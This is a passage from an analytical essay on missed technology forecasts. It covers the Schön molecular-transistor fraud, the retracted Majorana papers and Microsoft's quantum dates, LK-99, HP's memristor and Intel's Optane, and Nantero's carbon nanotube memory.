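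Schön's most important claims for computing came last. On 18 October 2001 his group reported a transistor made from a single layer of molecules, and on 8 November one made from a single molecule, according to Physics World's *Molecular electronics claims called into question* (2002). A year earlier, Reed and Tour had said that the molecular transistor was missing, and Schön now seemed to have found it. In Laser Focus World's *Bell Labs Scientists Build the World's Smallest Transistor*, Bell Labs vice president Federico Capasso said the work might become "the cornerstone of a new nanoelectronics era".

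That December the journal Science named molecular circuits its Breakthrough of the Year. According to Physics World, Schön's paper on his transistor was one of about five key papers behind the choice, though people sometimes describe the award as being for his work. The UCLA group, whose rotaxane circuits were also among the results, had nothing to do with the fraud.

### Why other physicists believed him

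Schön's collaborators were a large part of the reason physicists believed his results. Bertram Batlogg, the senior author on many of the papers, was one of the most eminent physicists in the field, and Christian Kloc had spent years learning to grow exceptionally pure crystals. When other laboratories failed to reproduce the results, many physicists took the failures as a sign of how good the Bell Labs team was.

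Schön's results also looked right because he adjusted his data to match established predictions, as the historian David Kaiser explains in his American Scientist review (2009) of Eugenie Samuel Reich's book on the case. Peer review helped him do this, since referees told him which extra measurements would convince a sceptic and he then supplied them. Nature and Science were both looking for more papers in materials science and nanotechnology, and Science published Schön's papers more than 25 per cent faster than its average.

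Bell Labs was short of money. Its physical research laboratory lost half its staff between 1997 and 2001, and Schön had three managers in a few months of 2001. His discoveries cost little, and managers began telling other scientists to be more like him. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) reports that management knew of problems in the autumn of 2001 but attributed them to sloppiness and poor record-keeping. Managers publicly praised the new transistors during the same months.

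David Goodstein, a Caltech physicist who taught research ethics, describes in *In the Matter of J. Hendrik Schon* (Goodstein, 2002) three conditions present in every case of scientific misconduct he had studied. The scientist is under career pressure, is sure of already knowing the right answer, and works in a field where experiments don't repeat exactly. On this view, a forger is trying to insert a truth into the record without doing the work. This fits Schön's case well, since he insisted to the end that he had observed the effects and that others would reproduce them.

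### What failed replications had shown

By the spring of 2002, laboratories in the United States and Japan had spent many months trying to repeat Schön's experiments. At Rice University, Doug Natelson tried and failed to make polythiophene, a plastic, superconduct. "Our devices just didn't act like their devices," he told Garisto (2022) for the article *September 2002*. Arthur Ramirez's group at Los Alamos got further than most. It used a gate to make carbon-60 conduct roughly as a metal would, but did not make it superconduct. The weak point was the group's oxide films, which broke down at about 15 million volts per centimetre. Schön had reported an average of 23 million, and superconductivity was thought to need as much as 80 million.

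None of this proved fraud. Results in this field depend heavily on the individual sample and on its maker's skill and luck, so a failure in one sample proved nothing about another, as Goodstein points out. Ball writes in *Philip Ball asks if fraud is a result of communication breakdowns* that highly skilled researchers assumed they were just being incompetent.

An industry can't be built on a device that only one person can make, using one machine in Konstanz, whether or not the device is real. Anyone predicting molecular computers in 2001 could therefore have set Schön's transistors aside simply because others had failed to reproduce them, without accusing anyone of fraud.

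Groups at IBM and Delft tested the single-layer transistors directly and published their results after the inquiry had reported. Semiconductor Digest's *Another nail in Schon's research coffin* (2003) dates the IBM results to 19 December 2002 and the Delft results to about three weeks later. The Delft group tried five kinds of molecule and got working devices from three. Only one of the three responded to the gate, and the response was weak, according to *Absence of strong gate effects in electrical measurements* (2003).

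### Identical noise

The fraud came to light when researchers inside Bell Labs noticed that a figure in the October paper in Nature closely resembled one in the November paper in Science, though the two graphs were supposed to describe different devices. They told Lydia Sohn, a physicist at Princeton, who laid one curve over the other and found that they matched at both ends, down to each random wiggle. Schön said he had mixed up the figures, and sent Science a correction.

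Paul McEuen of Cornell then found the same noise in a third paper, about a transistor made from a different material. He and Sohn later found two more sets of matching curves, which brought the number of suspect papers to six.

Matching noise is strong evidence of fraud because random noise should not repeat. Suppose a curve has 20 visible wiggles, each equally likely to go up or down. Two separate measurements would agree on all 20 about once in a million tries. New physics might explain a surprising result, but it can't explain repeated noise. The only innocent explanation is a clerical mistake, which becomes less believable with each new match.

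### The Beasley committee

In May 2002 Bell Labs asked Malcolm Beasley of Stanford to lead an inquiry with four other scientists. They sent questionnaires to all 20 co-authors and interviewed Schön and his three main collaborators. The *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) describes how little there was to examine. Schön had kept no proper laboratory records. He had deleted nearly all his raw data, reportedly because his computer lacked memory. He had damaged or thrown away every working device, and the machine in Konstanz no longer produced films as good as before. He had done nearly all the measurements alone, and no colleague had witnessed any of the most important results.

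Drafts of Schön's papers still existed as computer files, with the numbers behind the graphs embedded in them, so the committee could analyse the curves exactly. It examined 24 allegations involving 25 papers and found misconduct in 16 of the allegations. Six others were troubling but not proven, and two had no clear connection to a publication. Kaiser's review makes the common mistake of giving these as numbers of papers. The committee cleared the co-authors of misconduct, though it left open whether one of them had met his professional responsibilities. Physics Today makes clear that this was Batlogg. Bell Labs fired Schön at once and withdrew six US patent applications.

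The committee sorted the evidence into three classes.

Schön used the same measurements to represent different materials or conditions. One graph showed how the resistance of polythiophene changed with temperature at four charge densities. The committee found that one curve was a copy of another with every value but one multiplied by 3.96.

**Unrealistic precision.** Schön had circulated an unpublished paper giving the voltages at which his oxide films broke down. The voltages followed a bell curve so closely that he would have needed about 5,000 measurements. Physicists also expected breakdown voltages to follow a different curve.

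**Contradictory physics.** The single-layer transistors switched off too easily. In a transistor, the gate raises an energy barrier that electrons have to cross, and the number with enough energy to cross it falls exponentially as the barrier rises. To cut the current by a factor of 10, the gate voltage must change by at least

(kT/e) ln 10 ≈ 26 mV × 2.3 ≈ 60 mV

at room temperature, where kT is the thermal energy that also appears in Landauer's minimum and e is the charge of an electron. Schön's transistors needed far less, as MRS Bulletin's *Independent Committee Finds Scientific Misconduct in Investigation of Bell Labs Researcher* (2002) explains. Their shape was wrong too. A normal transistor has a channel about 10 times as long as its oxide is thick, so that the gate, and not the drain, controls the current. Schön's oxide was more than 10 times as thick as the channel was long.

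A reader could have checked the contradictory physics on the day the October paper appeared, using only the published graph, the stated dimensions and a rule that every transistor engineer knows. The IBM group later worked out the geometry in detail in *Evaluations and considerations for self-assembled monolayer field-effect transistors* and concluded that transistors with such short molecules and such thick oxide could not switch off or respond much to the gate.

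The repeated noise was also visible in print, but only to someone who compared several papers. The excessive precision was partly visible in print. A specialist noticed that one of Schön's bell curves was too perfect, and Kaiser says this prompted the first serious inquiry into his work. But the factor of 3.96 came from the hidden plotting data.

So the evidence that was easiest to check did not expose Schön. This may be partly because a result that breaks a known limit can be either false or a real discovery. His reputation rested on doing what others thought impossible, so a molecule that broke a limit known from silicon could look like another discovery.

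Commentators disagreed about whether the outcome was reassuring. Goodstein thought the system had worked. In the extract reprinted in *A physics fraudster's story* (2009), Reich objects that science did not correct itself, because the corrections came from a few individuals who chose to make them. Her description fits the events better, since an inquiry began only within weeks of a few people comparing graphs, after two years of failed replications had not prompted one.

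### The Majorana result of 2018

The Delft case concerned quantum computers, which store information in qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Most qubits easily lose their information when disturbed. Theorists proposed a sturdier kind, the topological qubit, based on Majoranas. These are patterns of electrons that behave like single particles and should appear in pairs, one at each end of a superconducting wire. The two ends would hold the information jointly, so a disturbance at one end wouldn't destroy it. Microsoft bet its quantum programme on this design.

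In 2018 Leo Kouwenhoven's group, working at Delft with Microsoft's support, published *Quantized Majorana conductance* in Nature. Theory predicted that a wire with Majoranas would have a conductance of exactly 2e²/h (h is Planck's constant), which corresponds to a resistance of about 13,000 ohms. The conductance had to stay at that value while the experimenters varied the magnetic field and two gate voltages, producing a plateau on a graph. The paper reported such a plateau.

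Two former members of the group obtained raw data and found that they didn't match the published figures. Nature published an expression of concern on 29 April 2020, and the authors retracted the paper on 8 March 2021. They apologised in the *Retraction Note* (2021) for "insufficient scientific rigour".

Four outside physicists examined the data for the university. Their report, *Nature paper "Quantized Majorana conductance"* (Brouwer, Ensslin and colleagues), found no fabrication, but the choice of which measurements to publish was misleading. In most scans, the conductance rose to a single peak as the magnetic field increased and then fell, with no plateau, and the peak height ranged from about 0.8 to 1.3 times the predicted value. Five scans from the same period reached the predicted value. "Quantized Majorana conductance" included only the one that dipped and then returned to that value,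 which made the peak look like a plateau. The conductance had returned because a stray charge moved inside the device. Another published graph stopped just where the conductance crossed the predicted value, although the full data continued up to 1.7 times that value.

The group's search method made this kind of error likely. They adjusted a device until its conductance was about the predicted value, then looked nearby for settings where it changed little, so any plateau they found would be close to that value. The group later discovered that its instruments had been miscalibrated and that the famous plateau was really at 1.1 times the predicted value. With the correct calibration, they would probably never have selected it.

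The choice of devices made the problem worse. The group made more than 60, measured 11 extensively and found two that behaved roughly as they hoped. A coincidence with a one-in-five chance should turn up about twice among 11 devices. The paper disclosed these numbers, and Brouwer and colleagues thought a critical reader could have spotted several flaws in the published figures. But the paper left out the best evidence, the scans that disagreed, which were in Delft.

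In 2022 the university ruled that Kouwenhoven and the first author had been partly negligent and partly culpably negligent, but had not violated scientific integrity. *Timeline retracted Majorana papers*, published by QuTech, the Delft institute where the group worked, also records the retraction of a second paper, from 2017.

A similar dispute in Copenhagen ended differently, with a correction. Charles Marcus, who also worked for Microsoft at the time, led a team that reported signs of Majoranas in another kind of wire. An outside panel examined data from 60 devices, four of which had appeared in the published paper. The panel found no misconduct and thought the main conclusions survived, but said the selection had hidden how much the results varied. Science issued the long correction in 2025, five years after publication, according to Scientific American's *Controversial Quantum-Computing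 Paper Gets a Hefty Correction*. No group has replicated the result. Marcus stands by it but accepts that someone could reasonably conclude Majoranas are too fragile to build computers from.

### Microsoft's dates

In 2018, soon after the Delft paper appeared, Microsoft's Julie Love told the BBC that the company would have a commercial quantum computer within five years. That put the deadline in 2023, so the computer is now three years late.

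In February 2025 Microsoft announced Majorana 1, which it called the first quantum processor to use topological qubits, and said that useful machines were years away, not decades. Nature published a paper on the device the same day, but the journal's editors stated in the accompanying review file that the results were not evidence of Majoranas in the device.

Microsoft announced a successor chip, Majorana 2, in June 2026. The company says the new qubits keep their quantum state for 20 seconds on average, compared with milliseconds for conventional qubits, according to *Microsoft's latest quantum chip is 1,000 times more reliable than its predecessor* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). *Microsoft announces an upgrade to its quantum chip* (Howlett, 2026) reports that physicists said the original chip had never worked. Later that month, another prominent expert disputed that Microsoft had a topological qubit.

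The argument is hard to settle because much of the evidence is indirect, a problem Posch (2026) raises in *Microsoft's Topological Quantum Computing Claims Once Again In Question*. A signal that lasts 20 seconds doesn't by itself show what produces it. HP's researchers had the same difficulty when they measured real switching but attributed it to the wrong material.

The new target is 2029. The Norwegian article *Microsofts nye kvantebrikke skal være 1000 ganger mer stabil* (Knudsen, 2026) describes the goal as "practical" quantum computers, and Maine Mirror's *Microsoft unveils AI-designed quantum chip, eyes 2029 debut* describes it as "commercially useful" ones. Neither term specifies what the machine would have to do, so the forecast will be hard to score. If a commercial machine arrives in 2029, it will be six years later than Microsoft promised in 2018.

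The dispute was still open in late 2026. In September, Microsoft agreed to give DARPA on-site access to its latest hardware at a new research centre in Maryland, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *DARPA is about to get close to Microsoft's biggest quantum gamble yet*. Nobody outside Bell Labs had that kind of access to Schön's devices.

### LK-99, July and August 2023

On 22 July 2023 a team in Seoul posted two papers online about LK-99, a material made from lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen. They said it was a superconductor at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to 127 °C. Every known superconductor needs either extreme cold or enormous pressure, so this would have transformed electronics and power transmission. Their evidence included a sharp drop in resistance at about 104 °C and a video of a sample partly floating above a magnet.

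LK-99 had a short recipe and cheap ingredients, so laboratories around the world started making it within days. Anyone could also bet on the outcome on prediction markets such as Manifold and Polymarket, where a contract's price serves as a running estimate of the probability.

The first replications, from Beijing and New Delhi, appeared around 31 July and found no superconductivity. Prices jumped on 1 August after a group in Wuhan released a video of a floating speck and a theorist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory posted calculations showing that LK-99 might have an electronic structure often associated with superconductors. Prices fell over the following week as more laboratories reported negative results. Around 7 August a team at Peking University showed that its samples were weakly magnetic in the same way as iron, which was enough to make them half-float. Researchers then attributed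 the drop in resistance to copper sulphide, an impurity left by the recipe, whose resistance falls sharply when its crystal structure changes at 104 °C. Traders had almost entirely dismissed the claim by 14 August, when a Max Planck institute in Stuttgart reported that pure crystals of LK-99 were an insulator.

The traders were right about the direction in the end, but the jump on 1 August is questionable. Suppose a trader gave LK-99 a 5 per cent chance and thought a video of a floating speck was three times as likely if the claim was true than if it was false. The odds would rise from 1:19 to 3:19, a probability of about 14 per cent. To justify even odds, the video would have had to be 19 times as likely if the claim was true, although ordinary magnetism can produce similar footage. The calculations deserved even less weight, because they were based on an unconfirmed crystal structure and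 did not show that the material superconducts.

### Time to correction

| Claim | Published | Outcome | Time taken | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schön's single-layer transistor | October 2001 | Finding of misconduct, September 2002 | 11 months | Fraud |
| Delft Majorana paper | March 2018 | Retraction, March 2021 | 3 years | Selective reporting, with a calibration error |
| Copenhagen Majorana paper | 2020 | Correction, 2025 | 5 years | Selective reporting |
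| LK-99 | July 2023 | Refuted by mid-August 2023 | Under 4 weeks | Honest error |

The transistor case makes the response to Schön look faster than it was, because some of his other disputed papers had stood since 2000. Even so, correcting his fraud took less time than correcting either Majorana paper. The speed of correction depended mostly on how easily outsiders could check the claim. They could make LK-99 with a furnace and compare the graphs in Schön's published papers. The Majorana wires took years of expertise to build, and only the raw data could show that the published results had been selected.

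Formal rules delay retractions further. Science would retract a paper only if all its authors agreed, so even after the Beasley report, Bell Labs had to get agreement from Schön's co-authors.

### How many missed dates this explains

By 2002, people and companies in molecular electronics had made five dated promises that they went on to miss: one from Heath, two from Williams in 1999, one from Molecular Electronics Corp., and HP's later forecast of a first product. Fraud doesn't explain any of these misses, because the first four promises date from 1999 and 2000, more than a year before Schön's molecular transistors, and the fifth was based on HP's own memory device. Schön's transistors didn't lead to another missed date either, since a Bell Labs manager had warned that they might have no practical use for a decade.

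Honest error is a more plausible cause of the failed forecasts than fraud. HP's forecasts assumed that the molecules did the switching, which was at least partly wrong. Selective reporting may have contributed to Microsoft's promise for 2023, because the Delft paper made the qubit seem much closer than it was. But even if the Majorana had been genuine, it would have been a single working device with nearly all the engineering still to do, so five years would have been very optimistic.

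These counts include only the problems that someone found. McEuen thought that a slightly less blatant forger could have succeeded, and selective reporting is harder to spot than fraud. Undetected cases could also have shaped forecasts indirectly, by drawing money and talented people into a field. Still, most of these promises depended on circuits that nobody had yet claimed to have built, as the people making them acknowledged, and honest data would not have made those circuits easier to manufacture.

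## Memristors and 3D XPoint memory

HP's researchers found that titanium oxide could produce the switching they had attributed to molecules. They then studied devices with an oxide film and no molecules.

HP hoped memristors would lead to a "universal memory", as fast as DRAM but able to keep its data without power. NAND flash, the kind of memory in phones and solid-state drives, already keeps data without power, but reading a byte from it takes about a thousand times as long as reading one from DRAM.

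### How a resistive cell stores a bit

A resistive memory cell is a thin film between two metal contacts. A strong voltage pulse changes the film's resistance, and the change remains when the power is off. Low resistance can stand for 1 and high resistance for 0. To read the bit, the chip applies a weaker voltage and measures the current.

HP's model of its own cell came from Strukov, Snider and colleagues, in *The missing memristor found*, which Nature published in 2008. The film is titanium dioxide, and part of it is short of oxygen. Each missing oxygen atom leaves a vacancy that acts as a positive charge and helps the film conduct. If the film has thickness D and the conducting part has thickness w, the resistance is

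R = R_on (w/D) + R_off (1 − w/D)

where R_on and R_off are the resistances of a fully conducting and a fully insulating film. A voltage in one direction pushes vacancies into the insulating part, so w grows and the resistance falls. The opposite voltage pulls them back. In the simplest case w is proportional to the total charge q that has flowed through the film, and the resistance is approximately

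M(q) = R_off (1 − μ R_on q/D²)

where μ measures how easily the vacancies move. Because of the D², the effect is a million times larger in a film nanometres thick than in one micrometres thick.

This simplest case would make a poor memory. Any voltage moves the boundary, so reading a bit would slowly erase it. It would also be slow. In the paper's example, vacancies need 10 milliseconds to cross a 10-nanometre film at one volt, about a million times as long as a DRAM read. Real films can do better because strong fields move the vacancies disproportionately fast, so a write pulse can flip the cell while a weak read pulse barely disturbs it.

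HP called the device a memristor, short for "memory resistor", after a circuit element that Leon Chua of Berkeley had proposed in 1971. Chua noticed that the resistor, capacitor and inductor each link two of the four basic circuit quantities (current, voltage, charge and magnetic flux), and that no element linked charge to flux. The missing element would obey v = M(q) i, so it would be a resistor whose resistance depends on the charge that has passed through it. HP's formula has this form, as long as the boundary stays inside the film.

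Critics replied that HP's cell was not Chua's device. Vongehr and Meng (2015), in *The Missing Memristor has Not been Found*, objected that the original hypothesis involved magnetism, while HP's cell would work even if magnetism did not exist. Abraham (2018), in *The case for rejecting the memristor as a fundamental circuit element*, agreed that the two devices differ and argued that neither is fundamental. The most direct evidence is *An experimental proof that resistance-switching memories are not memristors* (2019), which reports more than 60 tests on several kinds of cell. The cells' resistance did not even approximately depend on charge in the way the 1971 equation requires.

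Chua accepted HP's claim and later went further, stating that every two-terminal memory based on resistance switching is a memristor, whatever it is made of. *Memresistors and non-memristive zero-crossing hysteresis curves* (2012), a critical paper, quotes this statement. Reviews such as *Analysis and Applications of Neuromorphic Memristors in Artificial Intelligence Computing* (August 2026) still credit HP with confirming the prediction.

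The critics seem to be right about the 1971 device, but a cell can store data whether or not it is called a memristor. The definition matters for scoring because Chua's broad version also covers the phase-change memory that Intel and Micron later sold, which would make HP's forecasts look much better than they were. HP was promising its own oxide device, so its forecasts should be scored on that device.

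### HP's dates

In August 2010 HP agreed to develop the memory with the South Korean chipmaker Hynix, now SK hynix. In 2002 R. Stanley Williams had expected molecular switches to start replacing flash within ten years. *HP, Hynix to Commercialize the Memristor* (LaPedus, 2010) reports him saying that products with the new memory were due by the end of 2013. The Register's *HP starts a memristor-based space program to launch ... THE MACHINE* (2014) lists the dates that followed.

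In June 2014 HP announced plans for The Machine, a computer with the memristor as its central component. Specialised processors would share one large pool of memory through optical links, with no division between working memory and storage. HP's chief technology officer, Martin Fink, said the design could grow to 160 petabytes, with any byte reachable in under 250 nanoseconds. Three-quarters of HP Labs' researchers reportedly worked on it. Scientific American's *Transistor Successor Set to Bring on "The Machine" Age Soon* lists early memristor production for 2015, memory modules for 2016 and finished products for 2019.

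| Year of promise | What HP promised | Due | Delivered by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Products containing memristor memory | End of 2013 | Nothing |
| 2011 | A replacement for flash | Summer 2013 | Nothing |
| 2012 | The same, delayed | 2014 | Nothing |
| 2013 | 100-terabyte memristor drives | 2018 | Nothing |
| 2014 | Memristor memory modules | 2016 | Nothing |
| 2014 | The Machine as a product | 2019 or 2020 | A prototype using DRAM |

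In 2010 the first memristor product was expected in a little over three years. In 2014 it was still about two years away, so the expected wait had shrunk by only about one year over four years. That delay gave forecasters good reason to distrust the next date, even if they knew nothing about titanium dioxide.

Within a year, HP dropped memristors from the plan for The Machine in favor of ordinary DRAM and phase-change memory, according to Engadget's *HP abandons futuristic tech for its futuristic supercomputer* (2015). In November 2016, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which inherited the project when HP split in two, had a working prototype but no longer planned to sell The Machine as a complete system. A prototype it showed to the public in May 2017 had no memristors, according to TechCentral.ie's *HPE shows off The Machine prototype without memristors* (2017). The company still intended to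 test memristors in a third phase of the project.

One reason for the failure was lack of money. Hewlett Packard Enterprise told The Register that SK hynix spent most of its investment budget on its main business, DRAM and flash, and had too little left for memristors (*RIP HPE's The Machine product, 2014-2016*, 2016). The Register added that a successful memristor would have reduced SK hynix's own DRAM sales. HP had chosen a partner that could mass-produce the memory but had little reason to hurry. As of 2026 neither company sells memristor memory, so the 2010 promise is almost 13 years late.

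### What Intel and Micron claimed, and what they sold

Intel and Micron did bring a new memory to market, called 3D XPoint (pronounced "cross point"). When they announced it in July 2015, they described it as up to 1,000 times faster than NAND flash, with up to 1,000 times its endurance, and 10 times denser than DRAM (Intel and Micron, 2015). It used a crossbar layout like that of HP's rotaxane memory, but with two layers of cells and 128 billion cells on a chip. Each cell had a selector, a component that lets current through only above a certain voltage, so the chip could address one cell without a transistor beside it. The cells stored data in a phase-change material, which conducts well when its atoms form an orderly crystal and badly when they are jumbled.

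eWeek reported in 2015 that the chips would be available in 2016. Intel introduced its first products in 2017, under the name Optane, according to Clarke, in *Intel’s Optane memory business lost more than $500 million in 2020*. That is a slip of about one year, though Gwennap, in *Intel Finally Gives Up on Optane*, puts the delay at two. Optane came as solid-state drives and, from 2019, as memory modules that plugged into a server beside its DRAM.

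| | Claim in 2015 | Finished products or typical cells |
|---|---|---|
| Speed against flash | Up to 1,000 times | About 10 times, for a drive |
| Endurance against flash | Up to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Density against DRAM | 10 times | 3 to 4 times by cell area; 8 times by capacity in one test server |

The speed claim was reasonable for a bare cell. A table in *Emerging Memory Update 2019* (Handy and Coughlin, 2019) gives typical read times of 16 nanoseconds for phase-change memory and 10,000 for NAND flash, a factor of about 600. For writing, the factor is nearly 7,000. But *Extending Memory Capacity in Consumer Devices with Emerging Non-Volatile Memory* (2021) estimates that a whole Optane drive is only about ten times as fast as a flash drive. A faster cell doesn't reduce the time taken by the drive's controller, its connection to the processor and the software. If a flash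 drive spends 90 microseconds on the memory and 10 on everything else, even an instantaneous memory would make it only ten times as fast.

Handy and Coughlin put endurance at about 10,000 writes for flash and a million for phase-change memory. *An Architecture for Memory Centric Active Storage (MCAS)* (2021) also gives a million for 3D XPoint. These figures make 3D XPoint's endurance about 100 times that of flash, but the claim of "up to" 1,000 times could still hold against flash that wears out after 1,000 writes. The cell-area figure in the table comes from Handy and Coughlin's cell sizes, adjusted for 3D XPoint's two layers.

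The memory modules avoided the delays of a drive, and users could compare them directly with DRAM. *Basic Performance Measurements of the Intel Optane DC Persistent Memory Module* (Izraelevitz, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports 305 nanoseconds for a random read, compared with 81 for DRAM. *A Prompt Report on the Performance of Intel Optane DC Persistent Memory* (2020) gives 374 and 93.5 nanoseconds. Optane's latency was about four times DRAM's in both papers, while *An Empirical Guide to the Behavior and Use of Scalable Persistent Memory* (2019) gives a factor of two to three.

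Writing was the bigger weakness. A processor handles memory in pieces of 64 bytes, but Optane worked internally in blocks of 256, so three-quarters of the work in a small scattered write was wasted. *The Kernel's Write* (2026) blames this on Intel's decision to present the memory to the processor as if it were DRAM. Optane also had to move data to spread the wear, and a read during a move could take 60 microseconds, over 160 times as long as usual.

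Optane's advantage was capacity. The server that Izraelevitz and colleagues tested could hold 1.5 terabytes of it per processor, against 192 gigabytes of DRAM. Software could also use it as storage without going through a file system. After programmers adapted the database RocksDB to do this, it ran 3.5 times as fast, but the same change made another database, Redis, only 20 per cent faster. Buyers therefore had to rewrite their software to get the full benefit, without knowing in advance how large it would be.

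### Sales, losses and closure

Intel lost $576 million on Optane in 2020, according to Blocks and Files' *Optane’s 2020 half billion dollar operating loss* (2022). The article estimates sales of $392 million for 2021, although the wording of Intel's filing suggests the figure may be for 2020. If so, Intel spent about $2.50 for every dollar of Optane it sold that year.

Micron did worse as a seller. It announced a 3D XPoint brand in 2016 but never shipped anything under it, and its only product, a high-end drive, reached just a few partners. By 2019 it owned the only factory equipped to mass-produce the memory, in Lehi, Utah. Tallis (2021) explains in *Micron Abandons 3D XPoint Memory Technology* that Intel's orders did not fill the factory and that the idle capacity cost Micron over $400 million a year. Micron gave up on the memory in March 2021, citing "insufficient market validation" in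 a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Micron to Sell 3D XPoint Memory Fab and Cease Further Development*. Three months later, Micron (2021) announced the sale of the factory to Texas Instruments for $900 million in cash.

Intel announced its own exit in July 2022 and wrote off $559 million of unsold stock. *Intel To Wind Down Optane Memory Business* (Smith, 2022) cites reports that Intel had about two years' supply of chips on hand. The research firm Objective Analysis estimated Intel's total losses on the technology at more than $7 billion, according to TechTarget.

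A single score for forecasts about 3D XPoint would be misleading, because reaching the market and displacing existing memory technologies are different outcomes, and success at the first was weak evidence for the second. Suppose that in 2015 a forecaster gave a 90 per cent chance that 3D XPoint would be on sale by the end of 2017, and a 90 per cent chance that it would take a tenth of the memory market by 2022. Only the first prediction came true, so the Brier scores are 0.01, which is excellent, and 0.81, which is very poor.

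### Why a new memory stays expensive

Optane was slower than DRAM, so it had to be cheaper, or people would simply buy more DRAM. Its small, stackable cells should have made that possible. But the cost of a gigabyte is

cost per gigabyte = wafer cost / (gigabytes per wafer × yield)

and small cells improve only the number of gigabytes per wafer. The other two terms depend on volume. A factory that runs at full capacity spreads its fixed costs over more wafers, and its engineers improve the yield by making the same chip again and again. Handy and Coughlin conclude that a new memory can have no price advantage without comparable scale. That leaves it in a trap, because it needs volume to become cheap and has to be cheap to win volume.

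NAND flash had the same problem at first. Although its cells were smaller than DRAM's, it cost more per gigabyte until 2004, when manufacturers were shipping about a third as many gigabytes of flash as of DRAM. By the end of 2014 it cost about a twentieth as much as DRAM. Flash had customers even while it was expensive, because cameras and music players needed memory that kept its contents without power, which DRAM couldn't do. Optane had few customers with a comparable need, since a server could already combine DRAM for speed with flash for storage.

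Intel sold Optane below cost while it waited for volume to rise, but established memory technologies kept getting cheaper. DRAM prices fell by 59 per cent between January 2018 and the spring of 2019, according to Handy and Coughlin. If DRAM had cost $100 at the start and Intel had priced the same amount of Optane at $50, the DRAM would have cost $41 by the end. Intel would have had to cut its price, and lose more on every module, to keep its original discount. In late 2020 Optane modules cost about half as much as DRAM per gigabyte, but about seven times as much as flash.

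### Where resistive memory sells in 2025 and 2026

Resistive memory has found a smaller market as memory built into other chips. Several chip foundries offer it and other new memories, though only as embedded memory and for niche uses, according to *A Rapid-prototyping CMOS-RRAM Integration Strategy* (2025). A foundry can add the cells among the metal wires above the finished transistors. In this market, resistive memory competes with the flash built into processors, which is much harder to shrink than the logic around it. A controller may also need only a few megabytes, so a high price per bit adds little to the price of the chip.

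*Modeling and Simulating Emerging Memory Technologies* (2025) finds that new non-volatile memories as a group still can't compete with mature ones on price. That group includes magnetic memory (MRAM), which Samsung has mass-produced since 2019. The tutorial's examples of specialised uses are a smartwatch with two-week battery life, image sensors from Samsung and Sony, and car controllers that the chipmaker NXP plans.

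Sales of resistive memory have been small. *The gap between academia and industry in resistive switching research* puts 2021 sales of embedded resistive memory at about $54 million. Stand-alone resistive chips, which in the article include phase-change memory, brought in $666 million, or 0.4 per cent of the stand-alone memory chip market. Much of that probably came from Optane, which Intel has since discontinued.

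The article also gives a forecast that embedded sales will grow by 95 per cent a year to reach about $2.9 billion in 2027. At that rate, sales in 2026 would be about $1.5 billion. Even $2.9 billion would be less than 2 per cent of the revenue from stand-alone memory chips in 2021.

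## Carbon nanotube memory and processors

NRAM, a new type of memory based on carbon nanotubes, never won even this small market. The American company Nantero promised it repeatedly for about 20 years. Over the same period, IBM and several universities tried to build processors from nanotubes, and the universities produced working chips.

### Why nanotubes, and what stands in the way

A carbon nanotube is a sheet of graphene, a layer of carbon one atom thick, rolled into a seamless cylinder a nanometre or two across. In a nanotube transistor, one or more tubes replace the strip of silicon between the source and the drain.

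A good channel is thin, so that the gate can shut off the current, and it lets charge move quickly. IEEE Spectrum's *How We’ll Put a Carbon Nanotube Computer in Your Hand* explains that these two aims conflict in very small silicon transistors, because the surfaces of a thinner channel slow the charge down. A nanotube is barely more than a nanometre thick, but charge can move through it many times faster than through silicon because its surface has no loose chemical bonds.

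The first obstacle is that some tubes are metallic, which depends on how the carbon sheet is rolled. Two whole numbers, n and m, count the steps around the tube in each of the sheet's two lattice directions. If n − m is divisible by 3, the tube conducts like a metal, and otherwise it is a semiconductor. About a third of the tubes in an ordinary batch are metallic. A metallic tube carries current at any gate voltage, so a transistor that contains one never switches off completely. If one of a transistor's six tubes is metallic and all six carry equal currents when the transistor is on, the off current is a sixth of the on current.

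Placing the tubes close enough together is another difficulty. Wilfried Haensch, who led IBM's nanotube team, wanted parallel tubes about 8 nanometres apart, but IBM's published results had them 200 nanometres apart, according to eeNews Europe's *IBM pledges nanotube transistor by 2020 or bust*. The electrical resistance between a metal contact and a tube also usually rises as the contact shrinks, and IBM's design needed contacts only about 10 nanometres long.

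The last obstacle is contamination. Nanotubes grow from particles of metals such as iron or cobalt, which can ruin silicon transistors, so chip factories keep these metals out. In a chip factory, "purity" means the absence of stray metal atoms, while circuit designers use the word for the share of tubes that are semiconducting.

The designer's kind of purity has to be extraordinarily high. IBM planned five or six tubes per transistor. Suppose a chip has a billion transistors with six tubes each, and 99.99 per cent of the tubes are semiconducting. The number of metallic tubes is

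10⁹ × 6 × (1 − 0.9999) = 600,000

and nearly every one of them is in a different transistor. At 99.9999 per cent there are still 6,000. For an even chance of a chip with no metallic tubes at all, only about one tube in 8.7 billion may be metallic.

Engineers can reduce the number of metallic tubes in two ways. They can sort the tubes in a liquid, using polymers that stick mainly to the semiconducting ones. Or they can build the circuit, use the gates to switch off the semiconducting tubes, and pass a current strong enough to burn out the metallic ones. They can also design circuits that work even with some metallic tubes in them.

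### Nantero's promises

Nantero, founded in 2001, avoided the placement problem by using a random mat of tubes, with hundreds between the two electrodes of each memory cell. According to the company, a voltage pulse pulled the tubes into contact, which lowered the resistance, and weak attraction then held them together without power. A reverse pulse shook them apart.

In April 2006 Nantero (2006) announced a working switch 22 nanometres across. It said that its process was compatible with production and used only existing tools, and that NRAM "will replace all existing forms of storage". That November, *Nantero Announces Routine Use of Nanotubes in Production CMOS Fabs* (2006) claimed that the company had resolved all the major obstacles to mass production, including contamination. Most experts, it said, had expected this to take a decade or two.

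| Year of promise | What was promised | Due |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | NRAM on the market | 2004 |
| 2005 | NRAM in production | End of 2006 |
| 2006 | Drop-in computer memory | 2007 |
| 2016 | A Fujitsu chip with built-in NRAM | End of 2018 |
| 2018 | Production at Fujitsu | 2019 |
| 2020 | Mass production at Fujitsu | 2020 |
| 2022 | Nantero's own memory chip | August 2024 |

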